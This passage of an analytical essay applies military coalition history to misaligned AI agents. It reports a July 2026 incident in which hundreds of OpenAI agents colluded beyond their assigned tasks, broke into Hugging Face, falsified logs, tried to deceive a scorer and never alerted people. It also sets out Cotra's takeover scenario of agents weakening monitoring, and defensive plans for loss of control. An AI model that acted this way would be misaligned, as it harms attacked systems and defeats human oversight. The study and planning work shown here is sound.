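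A very strong state can often both insist on providing the commander and win the war. Prussia in 1870, the Soviet Union against Japan at Nomonhan in 1939 and the United States in the Pacific all led coalitions that Morey counts as unified, but they would have been formidable under almost any command arrangement. In the Gulf War, an American and a Saudi general shared the command, and the coalition won overwhelmingly without a single commander.

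Morey's model compares the total power of the two sides but does not account for how evenly partners shared it. He admits that his measure of power is crude, because it counts everything a country has at home, even when the country can send only a fraction of it to a distant war. Surprisingly, power had no clear effect in his results, probably because it was measured poorly. Some of the advantage he attributes to command may therefore come from having strong members.

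He suggests that a leading state can also make up for a lack of trust. Hungary and Romania both fought beside Germany against the Soviet Union, but they were such bitter rivals that the Germans had to keep their armies apart. Once, when a Romanian unit moved in behind a Hungarian one, the Hungarian commander threatened to turn round and face it. Both countries could still work with Germany. In such a coalition, the strong partner holds the members together, and the form of command may matter much less.

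The battle data raise the same problem. About a third of the coalitions included American forces, and these won much more often than they lost. If they won 70 per cent of their battles, for example, the other coalitions won only about 46 per cent, hardly better than armies fighting alone. *The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* (2025) also points to the strength of individual members. It models how much effort each partner makes and finds that population and economic characteristics matter most for military effectiveness.

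Mahoney examines the balance between partners directly and reaches a result less favorable to unified command. Command institutions improved strategic performance in coalitions whose members had roughly equal bargaining power, but hampered it in others. If this is right, Morey's single average combines coalitions that a common command helped with others that it hindered. The case for one commander would then be strongest among partners of similar strength, such as Britain and France in 1918, who also have the most reason to argue over which of them should provide the commander.

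## Would AI agents act as one adversary? The argument and the evidence to 2026

The coalitions in these studies fought human enemies, who also had reluctant allies and quarrelling generals. Some AI researchers fear that misaligned AI agents would not be divided in this way. An AI agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using software tools. A developer can run thousands of copies of one model at once, and these copies might be able to act together without bargaining first.

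### Why copies might cooperate

The argument assumes that the agents would have compatible goals, could rely on each other's messages, and would not abandon the common plan for individual advantage. Copies of one model seem well suited to meet these conditions because they share the same training, can exchange messages in seconds, and can predict each other's behavior fairly well. They would not need a treaty or a transfer of authority to act together.

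*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) describes where such cooperation could lead. Cotra had helped investigate a July 2026 attack by agents of the American developer OpenAI on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In her scenario, agents first keep a hidden group running inside an AI company, which she thinks they will probably be able to do within about six months of the investigation. The group then recruits newer models, weakens the company's monitoring, and gradually takes over its work, including building the next models. By then, governments and armies may depend on those models, which would let the group seize power. Cotra does not entirely assume that agents will share aims, since those in her scenario have to try to make each new generation loyal to the group.

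Game theory offers one explanation of how copies of an AI agent could cooperate without a treaty. In open-source game theory, each player is a program that can read the other's code before it chooses. Suppose two programs earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Ordinary players who meet only once should both cheat. But a program can follow the rule "cooperate only if the other program is identical to me". Two copies of it earn 3 each, and replacing one with a program that cheats lowers that player's score from 3 to 1, because the remaining copy detects the difference and cheats too.

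Real agents rarely see each other's code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that they may know little more than that they come from the same model family or company. If an agent in the same game expects the other to match its choice with probability *p*, cooperating earns it 3*p* on average and cheating earns *p* + 5(1 − *p*). Cooperating therefore has the higher average payoff only if *p* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. This calculation treats the agent's choice as evidence of what the other will do, which not all decision theorists accept.

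### Why they might divide

Several companies build advanced models and train them differently, so misaligned systems from two companies might have different goals and compete for the same computers. Even copies of one model could oppose each other if one were assigned to guard a network and another to break into it. Agents may also be unable to tell who wrote a message, so defenders could send them false ones. Some AI systems might stay loyal to their users and help stop the others.

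Experiments with simple games support the first two objections. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, over 51,906 trials. In coordination games, where players gain by matching their choices, the models behaved much alike, with a standard deviation of 6 per cent of the average. But their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

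A model's developer was the best predictor of how cooperative it was, but cooperation also changed between generations of the same developer's models. Cooperation by OpenAI's models fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent over four generations, while Google's rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent. The newest Google models cooperated in the earlier rounds of a repeated game but always cheated in the last, when nobody could punish them afterwards. Anthropic's leading models still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round. A group that included both might cooperate only until the others could no longer punish the Google models.

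Even strategies from the same model can differ when the instructions differ. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) measured how readily strategies with an aggressive or a cooperative attitude cooperated.

| Model | Aggressive against aggressive | Aggressive against cooperative | Cooperative against cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 | 0% | 30% | 99% |
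| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 9% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 63% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1% | 3% | 100% |

A third experiment, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), told models how similar they were to the other player. Models responded in drastically different ways. When they judged the similarity themselves from another model's written reasoning, they consistently rated it high. That could help agents from different developers cooperate, but could also make them easy to deceive.

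These games are short and their stakes are artificial, so they are weak evidence of how AI agents would behave in a long joint project. GPT-5 Nano cooperated least of the models Affonso tested, yet other OpenAI models went on to work together in July 2026 on a scale that surprised even the investigators.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could attack software, and assigned each agent a program to break into using a particular flaw. It meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. Many of the tasks turned out to be impossible. Some agents looked for ways to cheat, noticed traces of other agents in a software service they all used, and began leaving messages there.

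METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the period up to 13 July. METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, sent two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents gained control of parts of the company's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's report.

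The agents organized themselves quickly. Within three hours of the first message, 53 of them were posting on the board. Early on 11 July one agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server reveal private data, and the number of agents joining the attack per hour peaked about four hours later. By comparison, Eisenhower's staff needed almost a day in 1944 to transfer two armies to another commander, which was fast for a coalition.

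The agents had no supreme commander. One long-running agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of the 30 agents METR sampled had received work traceable to it. Different agents took the lead against Hugging Face. None of these coordinators could punish an agent that refused, so the arrangement was closer to unity of effort than to unity of command.

### Those who stayed out

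About 500 of the agents on the board did not join the attack, but few of them seem to have refused. METR looked at 533 agents that were active at the time and had been on the board for at least four hours. More than 90 per cent joined quickly, so at most 53 of them stayed out. Many of the other agents that did not join had presumably stopped running before the attack began or arrived after it had faded.

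METR describes one clear refusal, in which an agent judged the activity malicious and decided to avoid it. Another agent continued the attack but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering (tricking a person into giving access).

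Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and continued anyway. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting people, and none did so. For a defender, the lack of alerts matters more than the number of agents that stayed out, because an agent that quietly leaves an attack gives no warning of it.

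Tens of thousands of agents were running, and most never used the board. METR studied only those that had interacted with it, so its figures measure how agents behaved after finding a group, but not how likely an agent is to look for one.

### Fast messages, unreliable messages

The agents invented many of the working habits of a headquarters. They assigned owners to shared resources, placed holds on changes and let each other veto plans. When the owner of one shared file stopped answering, another agent waited, announced a countdown and then restored a missing copy. The owner later returned and thanked that agent.

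Other agents ignored holds or overwrote each other's work. One put a risky proposal to the board, allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when nobody answered. Another persuaded colleagues to hurry their plans because it wrongly expected their machines to restart.

Anyone on the board could also post under any name. On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. Agents then began to sign messages cryptographically, which lets a reader check that two messages come from the same sender. At least 19 agents adopted the system that day and sent 429 signed messages, but one agent acted on a signature without checking it. A defender could probably have exploited this weakness, though METR reports no attempt to do so.

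The agents' similarity also led them to share a mistake. A paper about the test led them to believe that an automated scorer would examine how each of them had reached its answer. They already knew how to produce the right answers, but they spent days trying to deceive this scorer. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so they could have just submitted their answers. Disagreement often wastes time among human allies, but here an agent that disagreed might have saved the others a great deal of work.

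### Loyalty or a common problem?

METR saw no free-riding, in which an agent takes help from others while working only for itself. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own results to gain information for the rest. One still had much of its working budget left and hesitated before agreeing to end its run for the group.

This loyalty had limits. Many volunteers had little time left or believed they had already failed. The agent that first proposed one series of risky experiments cancelled its own experiment a few minutes before finishing, because it thought the danger to its task outweighed the benefit. METR had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in the peak hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 21 as interested in helping the other agents; an agent could have several motives. The investigators did not have time to check these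 classifications closely.

The test also gave the agents very little reason to conflict. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board came from the 22 per cent that no model had ever solved. The agents had the same problem, and one agent's success took nothing from another. Their situation mostly resembled the coordination games in which Affonso found that models from every developer behaved alike. Haig and Pétain also shared an enemy, but a division sent to one was unavailable to the other. The July agents never had to make such a choice between whole groups with rival aims.

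### Would other models do the same?

OpenAI calls the incident "an outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together through an official tool. In rare cases during training, the models learned to improvise other channels, which the training then rewarded. They may therefore have cooperated as much because of this training as because they were copies.

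About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its customers' versions have. In its later tests, adding the instructions and software used in its products could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. These differences are real, although OpenAI has an interest in calling the event unusual.

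Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, tried to reproduce the behaviour with publicly available models. They ran 64 trials for each of four stages, with one real agent among simulated ones. They found it difficult to get the agent to ask others for help, but much easier when they told it that it had been trained to collaborate. In another stage, the Chinese model GLM 5.2 considered the other agents only 2 per cent of the time, even after clear signs that they existed. Its successor, GLM 5.3, did so 92 per cent of the time and often shared ways to break in.

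These results suggest that other developers' models can behave the same way and that the tendency can change sharply between versions. METR says other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards. But the reproduction is a poor test of whether a group would hold together, because a simulated colleague cannot betray anyone or change its mind. Neither the reproduction nor the July incident shows what agents from rival companies would do if they met and had conflicting aims.

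### AI systems on the defenders' side

People investigating the July attack also needed AI systems. According to Slocum and colleagues, Hugging Face used GLM 5.2 to study its own records after safeguards on other models hindered the work. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. Three people could not have read them in six days. Copies of the same model therefore took part in the attack and helped to investigate it.

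The copies investigating for METR often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying, and one failed to make clear that a deceptive act was malicious. METR found no case in which the copies lied to it, but could not rule out that they had. A defender may be safer using a model from another developer, since it is less likely to share the attackers' habits, though Slocum and colleagues found some of those habits in GLM as well.

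### How united an enemy to expect

States have good reason to plan for large groups of copies from one developer that cooperate quickly when they face the same obstacle. The July agents cooperated this way without treaties or a single commander, and they carried out a serious attack despite poor communications. They lost most of their leaders on 12 July, when many runs ended at once for reasons METR could not establish, and activity fell soon afterwards. Agents that controlled their own computers might be harder to stop.

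There is much less support for expecting all misaligned AI systems to form one side. Models differ between developers and versions, and the same model can behave differently under different instructions. Nobody has observed a large group of agents divide something each wanted, so the premise that none would defect is largely untested. Still, a coalition would be unwise to rely on its enemies quarrelling, since about 700 agents from one company were enough to break into another company.

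## 2023 to 2026: proposals for a coalition defence against misaligned AI

Misaligned agents can do damage in a country whose government has no control over them. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that, after the attack on Hugging Face, Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government health data portals. Australian officials could repair the portal, but only OpenAI or the American government could readily have stopped the agent. Since 2023, several writers have proposed that states prepare for such cases together, but they disagree about who should belong to the coalition and what its members should share.

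### Shared laboratories and shared assessments

In 2023, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of modern AI, made an early proposal in the *Journal of Democracy* for governments to support a network of non-profit laboratories in several countries. The laboratories would study how to make powerful AI safe and prepare defences against systems that escaped control. He preferred several laboratories to one, partly so that no single organization could misuse what it built. The states would share money, research and oversight, but no laboratory would command another.

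Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) proposed a smaller and more secretive coalition in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, a Hoover Institution essay. The coalition would prepare for hostile people or governments using the most advanced AI, and for people losing control of a misaligned model. The United States and Britain already had AI safety institutes that jointly tested some companies' models before release. Zelikow and colleagues proposed building the coalition around these two institutes and then deciding which other allies to admit.

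Members would pool expertise, research results, energy and capital. They would assess threats and develop countermeasures, some of which would need classified data that companies don't have. They might also train models to do harm, in order to learn what an enemy could build and how to recognize it. The essay calls this a "morally challenging necessity".

The work would be too sensitive for a large membership. The essay compares the choice of members to the arguments between 1942 and 1963 over which allies should share American nuclear secrets. It proposes that membership should not be automatic even for the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. China would stay outside the small group but could join a wider group of states that supply computing hardware.

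Zelikow and colleagues leave regulation to each government and describe no commander. They suggest that governments prepare a list of extraordinary measures for securing the most advanced models, and each government would presumably carry out these measures itself. The small circle would therefore have roughly the authority of the Supreme War Council in 1917, which could study the war and recommend changes. Its members would be better informed than the Council's, but none of them could order a data centre to be shut down.

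### A coalition led by rivals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, wants states to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until they know how to build it safely. *The Coalition* (2025), by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, compares this halt to a defensive military alliance. The United States and China would probably lead the coalition. Its members would accept shared restrictions, monitor computing power, control exports of AI chips and the machines that make them, and use inducements and threats to make others comply.

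MIRI's essay argues that deterrence would not be enough, because some companies and governments would want the wealth and power of a superintelligence whatever the risk. The coalition would have to make it impossible for them to build one. Its first opponents would therefore be people, and it might never fight an AI system.

The essay lists rivals who joined forces against a common enemy, from Athens and Sparta to the Western Allies and the Soviet Union. It also cites the united front of Chinese Nationalists and Communists, which it dates from 1936 to 1946. That is a poor precedent, because Nationalist troops destroyed a Communist column in January 1941, halfway through that period. The Soviet example is better, but it supports a narrower agreement than MIRI wants. Stalin accepted a date for the invasion of France but refused to let Americans inspect his airfields. A halt would probably need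 inspections of that kind, since a government can hide a research project much more easily than an offensive.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team acknowledges that critics could say the threat from misaligned AI is not clear, external or defeatable. It replies that the threat will become clearer with time, and hopes this will happen soon enough for states to act. It also thinks people could come to see a data centre full of brilliant AI systems as a hostile foreign power.

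A harder problem is keeping the coalition together. The essay says that coalitions last only as long as the threat does, and that the halt might have to continue for decades. The wartime allies could see that the German army was still there, but if the halt succeeded, nobody would see a superintelligence, and some members would probably conclude that the danger had been exaggerated.

### Plans for the emergency itself

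Research on what to do after people lose control of an AI system is more recent. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) summarizes several studies that RAND, the American research organization, published in 2025. One sets out a framework for emergency preparedness that emphasizes coordination between the many organizations involved. Another argues that governments urgently need to start planning, and outlines the institutions they would need first. A third examines ways to stop a rogue system worldwide, including specialized AI tools, an internet shutdown and a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. It describes a complete shutdown of the world's networks as particularly difficult.

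Gruetzemacher also distinguishes between accidental and adversarial loss of control. In an accidental case, systems interact too fast for people to supervise them, but none of them is trying to escape control. For these cases he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs designed to be reset quickly, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall sharply. In an adversarial case, a system works against the people trying to stop it. Officials then need to choose each measure deliberately and keep it in place until they verify that the threat is gone. The table gives his examples of both.

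| Severity | Adversarial: deliberate steps | Accidental: circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0: up to a single data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, defensive AI | Automatic kill switches, required human approval |
| Class 1: significant limits on infrastructure | Dividing or shutting down networks, denying computing power, a coordinated international response | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, dividing national networks |
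| Class 2: widespread shutdown of infrastructure | Shutting down power and production, despite catastrophic harm | Shutdowns across several countries, cutting links between their infrastructure |

The most severe measures could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would normally require very strong evidence and the highest political approval for them. He is wary of making them automatic, because a false alarm could be a disaster in itself.

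Stopping the system is only the first stage, because a rogue AI could have hidden dormant copies of itself on ordinary people's devices before the crisis, to restart once governments relaxed their measures. If officials restored the networks without removing these copies, they would face the same threat again.

The paper sets aside the question of sovereignty. It says dealing with a system spread across several countries would require either coordination or "unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty". It recommends agreeing on international protocols in advance but does not specify who would give orders under them.

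### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have taken a small step towards coordination. On 24 September 2026, a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether Beijing had agreed to an emergency hotline for AI incidents. The spokesman did not confirm it and referred the journalist to earlier statements and to the responsible department (Yicai, *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？*, 2026). The next day, the White House announced that the two countries would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and hold a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. China confirmed both plans on 26 September, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

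By late November neither government had announced that the channel was operating, and there were no public reports of its use. Before the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still described the channel as something to be established (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). At the meeting, the presidents promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

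The two governments still have to settle some basic questions. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks what will count as an incident and who will sit at each end of the line. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree when one must notify the other. A warning from one government to the other would be of little use if the company had reported the incident a week late.

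Such a channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If American AI agents broke into Chinese power stations, Washington would need a way to persuade Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. Soviet and American commanders had a similar problem in 1944, when American fighters struck a Soviet column by mistake. But a channel would give neither government authority over the other's data centres. Even the Doullens agreement of 1918 provided more authority, since it gave Foch the task of coordinating the Allied armies.

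The presidents also agreed in Shenzhen that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that, according to Bessent, this means no major military operation should begin without a person involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. If the agreement covered attacks on another country's computers, it would rule out some automatic responses to a rogue system there. Nothing suggests that the two governments have discussed this case.

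President Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A joint authority over American data centres therefore seems very unlikely soon, and a coalition would probably have to begin with states that already trust each other.

### What Norland might hand over

None of these proposals specifies what authority an international commander would hold in an AI emergency. The following hypothetical arrangement applies the military precedents to the problem. None of the writers above has endorsed it.

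Suppose Norland, the imaginary state that lent a brigade to a coalition, sets up a joint emergency centre with four neighbours. The centre has a director and a mixed staff. Norland delegates some powers to the centre and keeps others. Its parliament has passed a law requiring Norland's companies to obey certain orders from the director as if they came from the Norland government.

| Power | Who decides | When Norland can appeal | When the authority lapses |
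|---|---|---|---|
| Declare a suspected incident | The director, if the evidence meets agreed conditions | At any time | After 24 hours, unless three of the five governments confirm it |
| Isolate a listed network or one data centre | The director, using pre-delegated authority | After obeying | After 24 hours, unless Norland renews it |
| Stop all large data centres | A Norland minister on call, at the director's request | No appeal needed, because Norland decides | After 72 hours, unless Norland renews it |
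| Shut down electricity | The Norland government | No appeal needed | Norland never delegates it |

The power to isolate networks resembles operational control (OPCON) because it applies only to listed systems, for one purpose and a short time. NATO's air defence is a precedent for using such a power before governments meet.

Norland appeals an order after obeying it, whereas Wavell's subordinates in 1942 could appeal before obeying. Norland can accept this because it can usually reconnect a network the next day, while a general cannot recover a lost battalion. But some disconnections do permanent harm, such as cutting off a hospital, so Norland would need to exclude hospitals and emergency services from the list before any crisis.

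A panel from the five governments could hear the appeal and decide whether the director had kept to the agreed conditions. It could not force Norland to stay disconnected, because Norland would keep the equivalent of full command over its own infrastructure. If Norland reconnected too early, its neighbours could cut their links with it. The neighbours would then be safer than troops are when the brigade beside them leaves, though they might lose services that ran on Norland's computers.

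The time limits have a serious weakness, because each government decides for itself whether to keep its networks isolated once the director's authority lapses. If four keep them isolated and the fifth reconnects, surviving copies of the rogue system could start again there. Longer limits would reduce this danger but leave more power with the director.

The power to declare an incident may cause more argument than any other, because the other powers depend on it. If all five governments had to agree, they could repeat the delays of the dual key in Bosnia. If any one of them could declare an incident alone, it could disrupt its neighbours by mistake or on purpose. The compromise is to let the director act for one day and then require a majority, which works only if a day is long enough to examine the evidence.

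### Two hours or two days

How much authority to delegate depends partly on how fast the threat grows. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 rogue agents and their number doubles every six hours. If five governments consult for 48 hours, the number doubles eight times, to 256,000. If the director acts after two hours, it grows to about 1,260 (1,000 × 2^(2/6)).

This comparison, which strongly favours delegation, assumes that the threat is real. A director who can act within two hours will sometimes disconnect systems that were working normally, and a full comparison must include the losses from these false alarms.

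Suppose the agents would do $10 million of damage at their original size, and the damage grows in proportion to their number. It would reach $2.56 billion after 48 hours and about $13 million after two, so acting early would save about $2.55 billion. Suppose also that stopping all of Norland's large data centres for a false alarm costs $500 million. If the alarm is real, Norland has to stop them in either case, so that cost cancels out. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is real. Acting early is cheaper on average if

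*p* × 2.55 > (1 − *p*) × 0.5

The chance must therefore be above about 16 per cent. Isolating one data centre might cost only $20 million. If that were enough to stop the agents, the director should do it even if the chance were only 1 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for slower threats.

| Number of agents doubles every | Growth in 2 hours | Growth in 48 hours | Isolate one data centre if the chance is above | Stop all large data centres if the chance is above |
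|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 1.26-fold | 256-fold | 0.8% | 16% |
| 12 hours | 1.12-fold | 16-fold | 12% | 77% |
| 24 hours | 1.06-fold | 4-fold | 40% | 94% |

Suppose the fastest of these threats produced 20 alarms a year and only one was real. Stopping every large data centre at each alarm would save about $2.55 billion a year, but the false alarms would cost $9.5 billion. Isolating one data centre at each alarm would cost $380 million a year. On these numbers, Norland should delegate the smaller power and keep the larger one, as in the arrangement above. But it would have to reconsider if isolating a single data centre rarely stopped the agents.

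All these numbers are invented, and real threats might not grow this way, because any group of agents eventually runs out of computers, targets or time. Consulting for two days would have been far too slow to prevent the July attack, but the attack would not have grown 256-fold in that time, because recruitment peaked within hours. A group that doubled every hour would quadruple before the director acted, so only an automatic circuit breaker might be fast enough.

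The calculation also adds together costs that fall on different countries. Norland pays for stopping its data centres, while its neighbours receive much of the protection. Haig made a similar complaint when Foch took his reserves to defend the French. If the five governments agreed in advance to share the cost of false alarms, Norland would be less likely to delay or refuse. But after several expensive mistakes, it might well withdraw the director's authority altogether.

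### Where the comparison with armies breaks down

Foch could mark the German positions on a map, but a coalition fighting misaligned AI may find the enemy on its members' own computers, perhaps in the same data centres that run their banks and hospitals. The July agents, for example, were on OpenAI's own systems. Carrying out an order to attack would then also damage a member's economy, and the member with the most data centres would usually suffer most. That member would have the most reason to question the evidence, and might be the only state able to check it.

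Governments also control much less of what they would need for this defence than they do in a conventional military coalition. A state can transfer a brigade because its soldiers already obey it. Zelikow and colleagues point out that private companies control the most advanced AI, and see no prospect of public institutions matching them in money, staff or knowledge. A government would first need legal authority over these companies, then staff who understood their systems. If only one company engineer knew how to stop a model safely, the director would depend on that engineer to carry out an order to stop it.

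A company with customers in many countries may also receive conflicting orders. If its headquarters is in one member state, its data centre in Norland and its hospital customers in a third state, all three governments have a reasonable claim to be consulted. Military coalitions usually avoided this problem because each soldier belonged to one country's army.

The director would also need to know that her messages were genuine. Agents in the July attack falsified logs to hide their activity, according to the Reuters account that VOA cites. A rogue system inside the coalition's network might forge a report that all was well, or an order to shut down a working power grid. The coalition would need telephones, codes and written instructions that did not depend on the networks it might have to disconnect. Human enemies have also intercepted and forged orders, but they could rarely do so inside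 every headquarters at once.

Automatic rules for lost communications create another danger. Gruetzemacher says that a circuit breaker should disconnect systems if the breaker is compromised. He also raises the possibility that, as a last resort, staff who cannot reach the people in charge of infrastructure should carry out even the most severe shutdown without further instructions. The first rule seems sensible for one data centre, but the second could allow an enemy to cause a catastrophe by cutting the telephone lines. States should not adopt the second rule unless it also requires some independent sign that people have lost control.

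Finally, it is difficult to decide when the director's powers should end. An enemy army can surrender and its soldiers can be counted, but a coalition might stop every rogue agent it knew about and still be unable to prove that none remained.

### Powers that nobody gives back

A centre that can disconnect networks could do great harm even if no AI misbehaves. A government might call an opposition party's website part of an incident to get it disconnected. The director's home country might persuade her to shut down a foreign competitor's data centres, and secrecy would make this hard to detect. The danger grows if the centre builds its own weapons. According to Gruetzemacher, one RAND study considers a "hunter/killer" AI that would search networks for rogue systems and destroy them. He expects such a program would have to be about as unconstrained as the system it was hunting. Whoever controlled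 it would have a powerful weapon and might lose control of it.

Emergency authority can last much longer than anyone intended. South Korea placed its forces under an American commander in 1950 only until the fighting ended, and it still has not regained wartime command of them. An AI emergency might have no clear end. If the centre kept its powers until it could prove that no dormant copy of the AI survived, it might keep them permanently.

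Supporters of emergency powers reply that the centre could be given power only to stop systems, not to take over a data centre and use it. This would help, although stopping an election website on polling day could still do harm. They add that governments could require the director to publish her reasons within a few days, and let courts punish orders given in bad faith. Time limits would also help, provided that only the governments could renew the powers.

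Bengio's preference for several laboratories is useful here because separate teams could check one another's evidence before the centre used its larger powers, and no single team would control all the defensive tools. The teams would take longer to agree, and they might all make the same errors if they used the same AI model. The extra time is probably worth it for an order that could cut off a country's electricity.

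Supporters can also argue that refusing to plan would not prevent an abuse of power, because frightened governments in an emergency would seize whatever powers they thought necessary, probably with fewer limits than they would accept in a calm debate. This argument is persuasive for small, temporary powers such as isolating a data centre, but much less so for a permanent centre with its own hunter/killer AI, which would be dangerous even when there was no emergency.

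Each member also needs to be able to leave. France could leave NATO's command in 1966 because it still had its own army and staff. If Norland let the joint centre employ all its experts and run all its defences, its legal right to withdraw would be of little use. Norland would need to keep some specialists of its own, and people who could restart its networks without the centre's help.

Gruetzemacher recommends making food, medicine and electricity supplies better able to survive a shutdown, arguing that leaders would then be more willing to authorize one when necessary. They might also be more willing to authorize an unnecessary one, so Norland should settle the limits on the director's powers before it strengthens these supplies.
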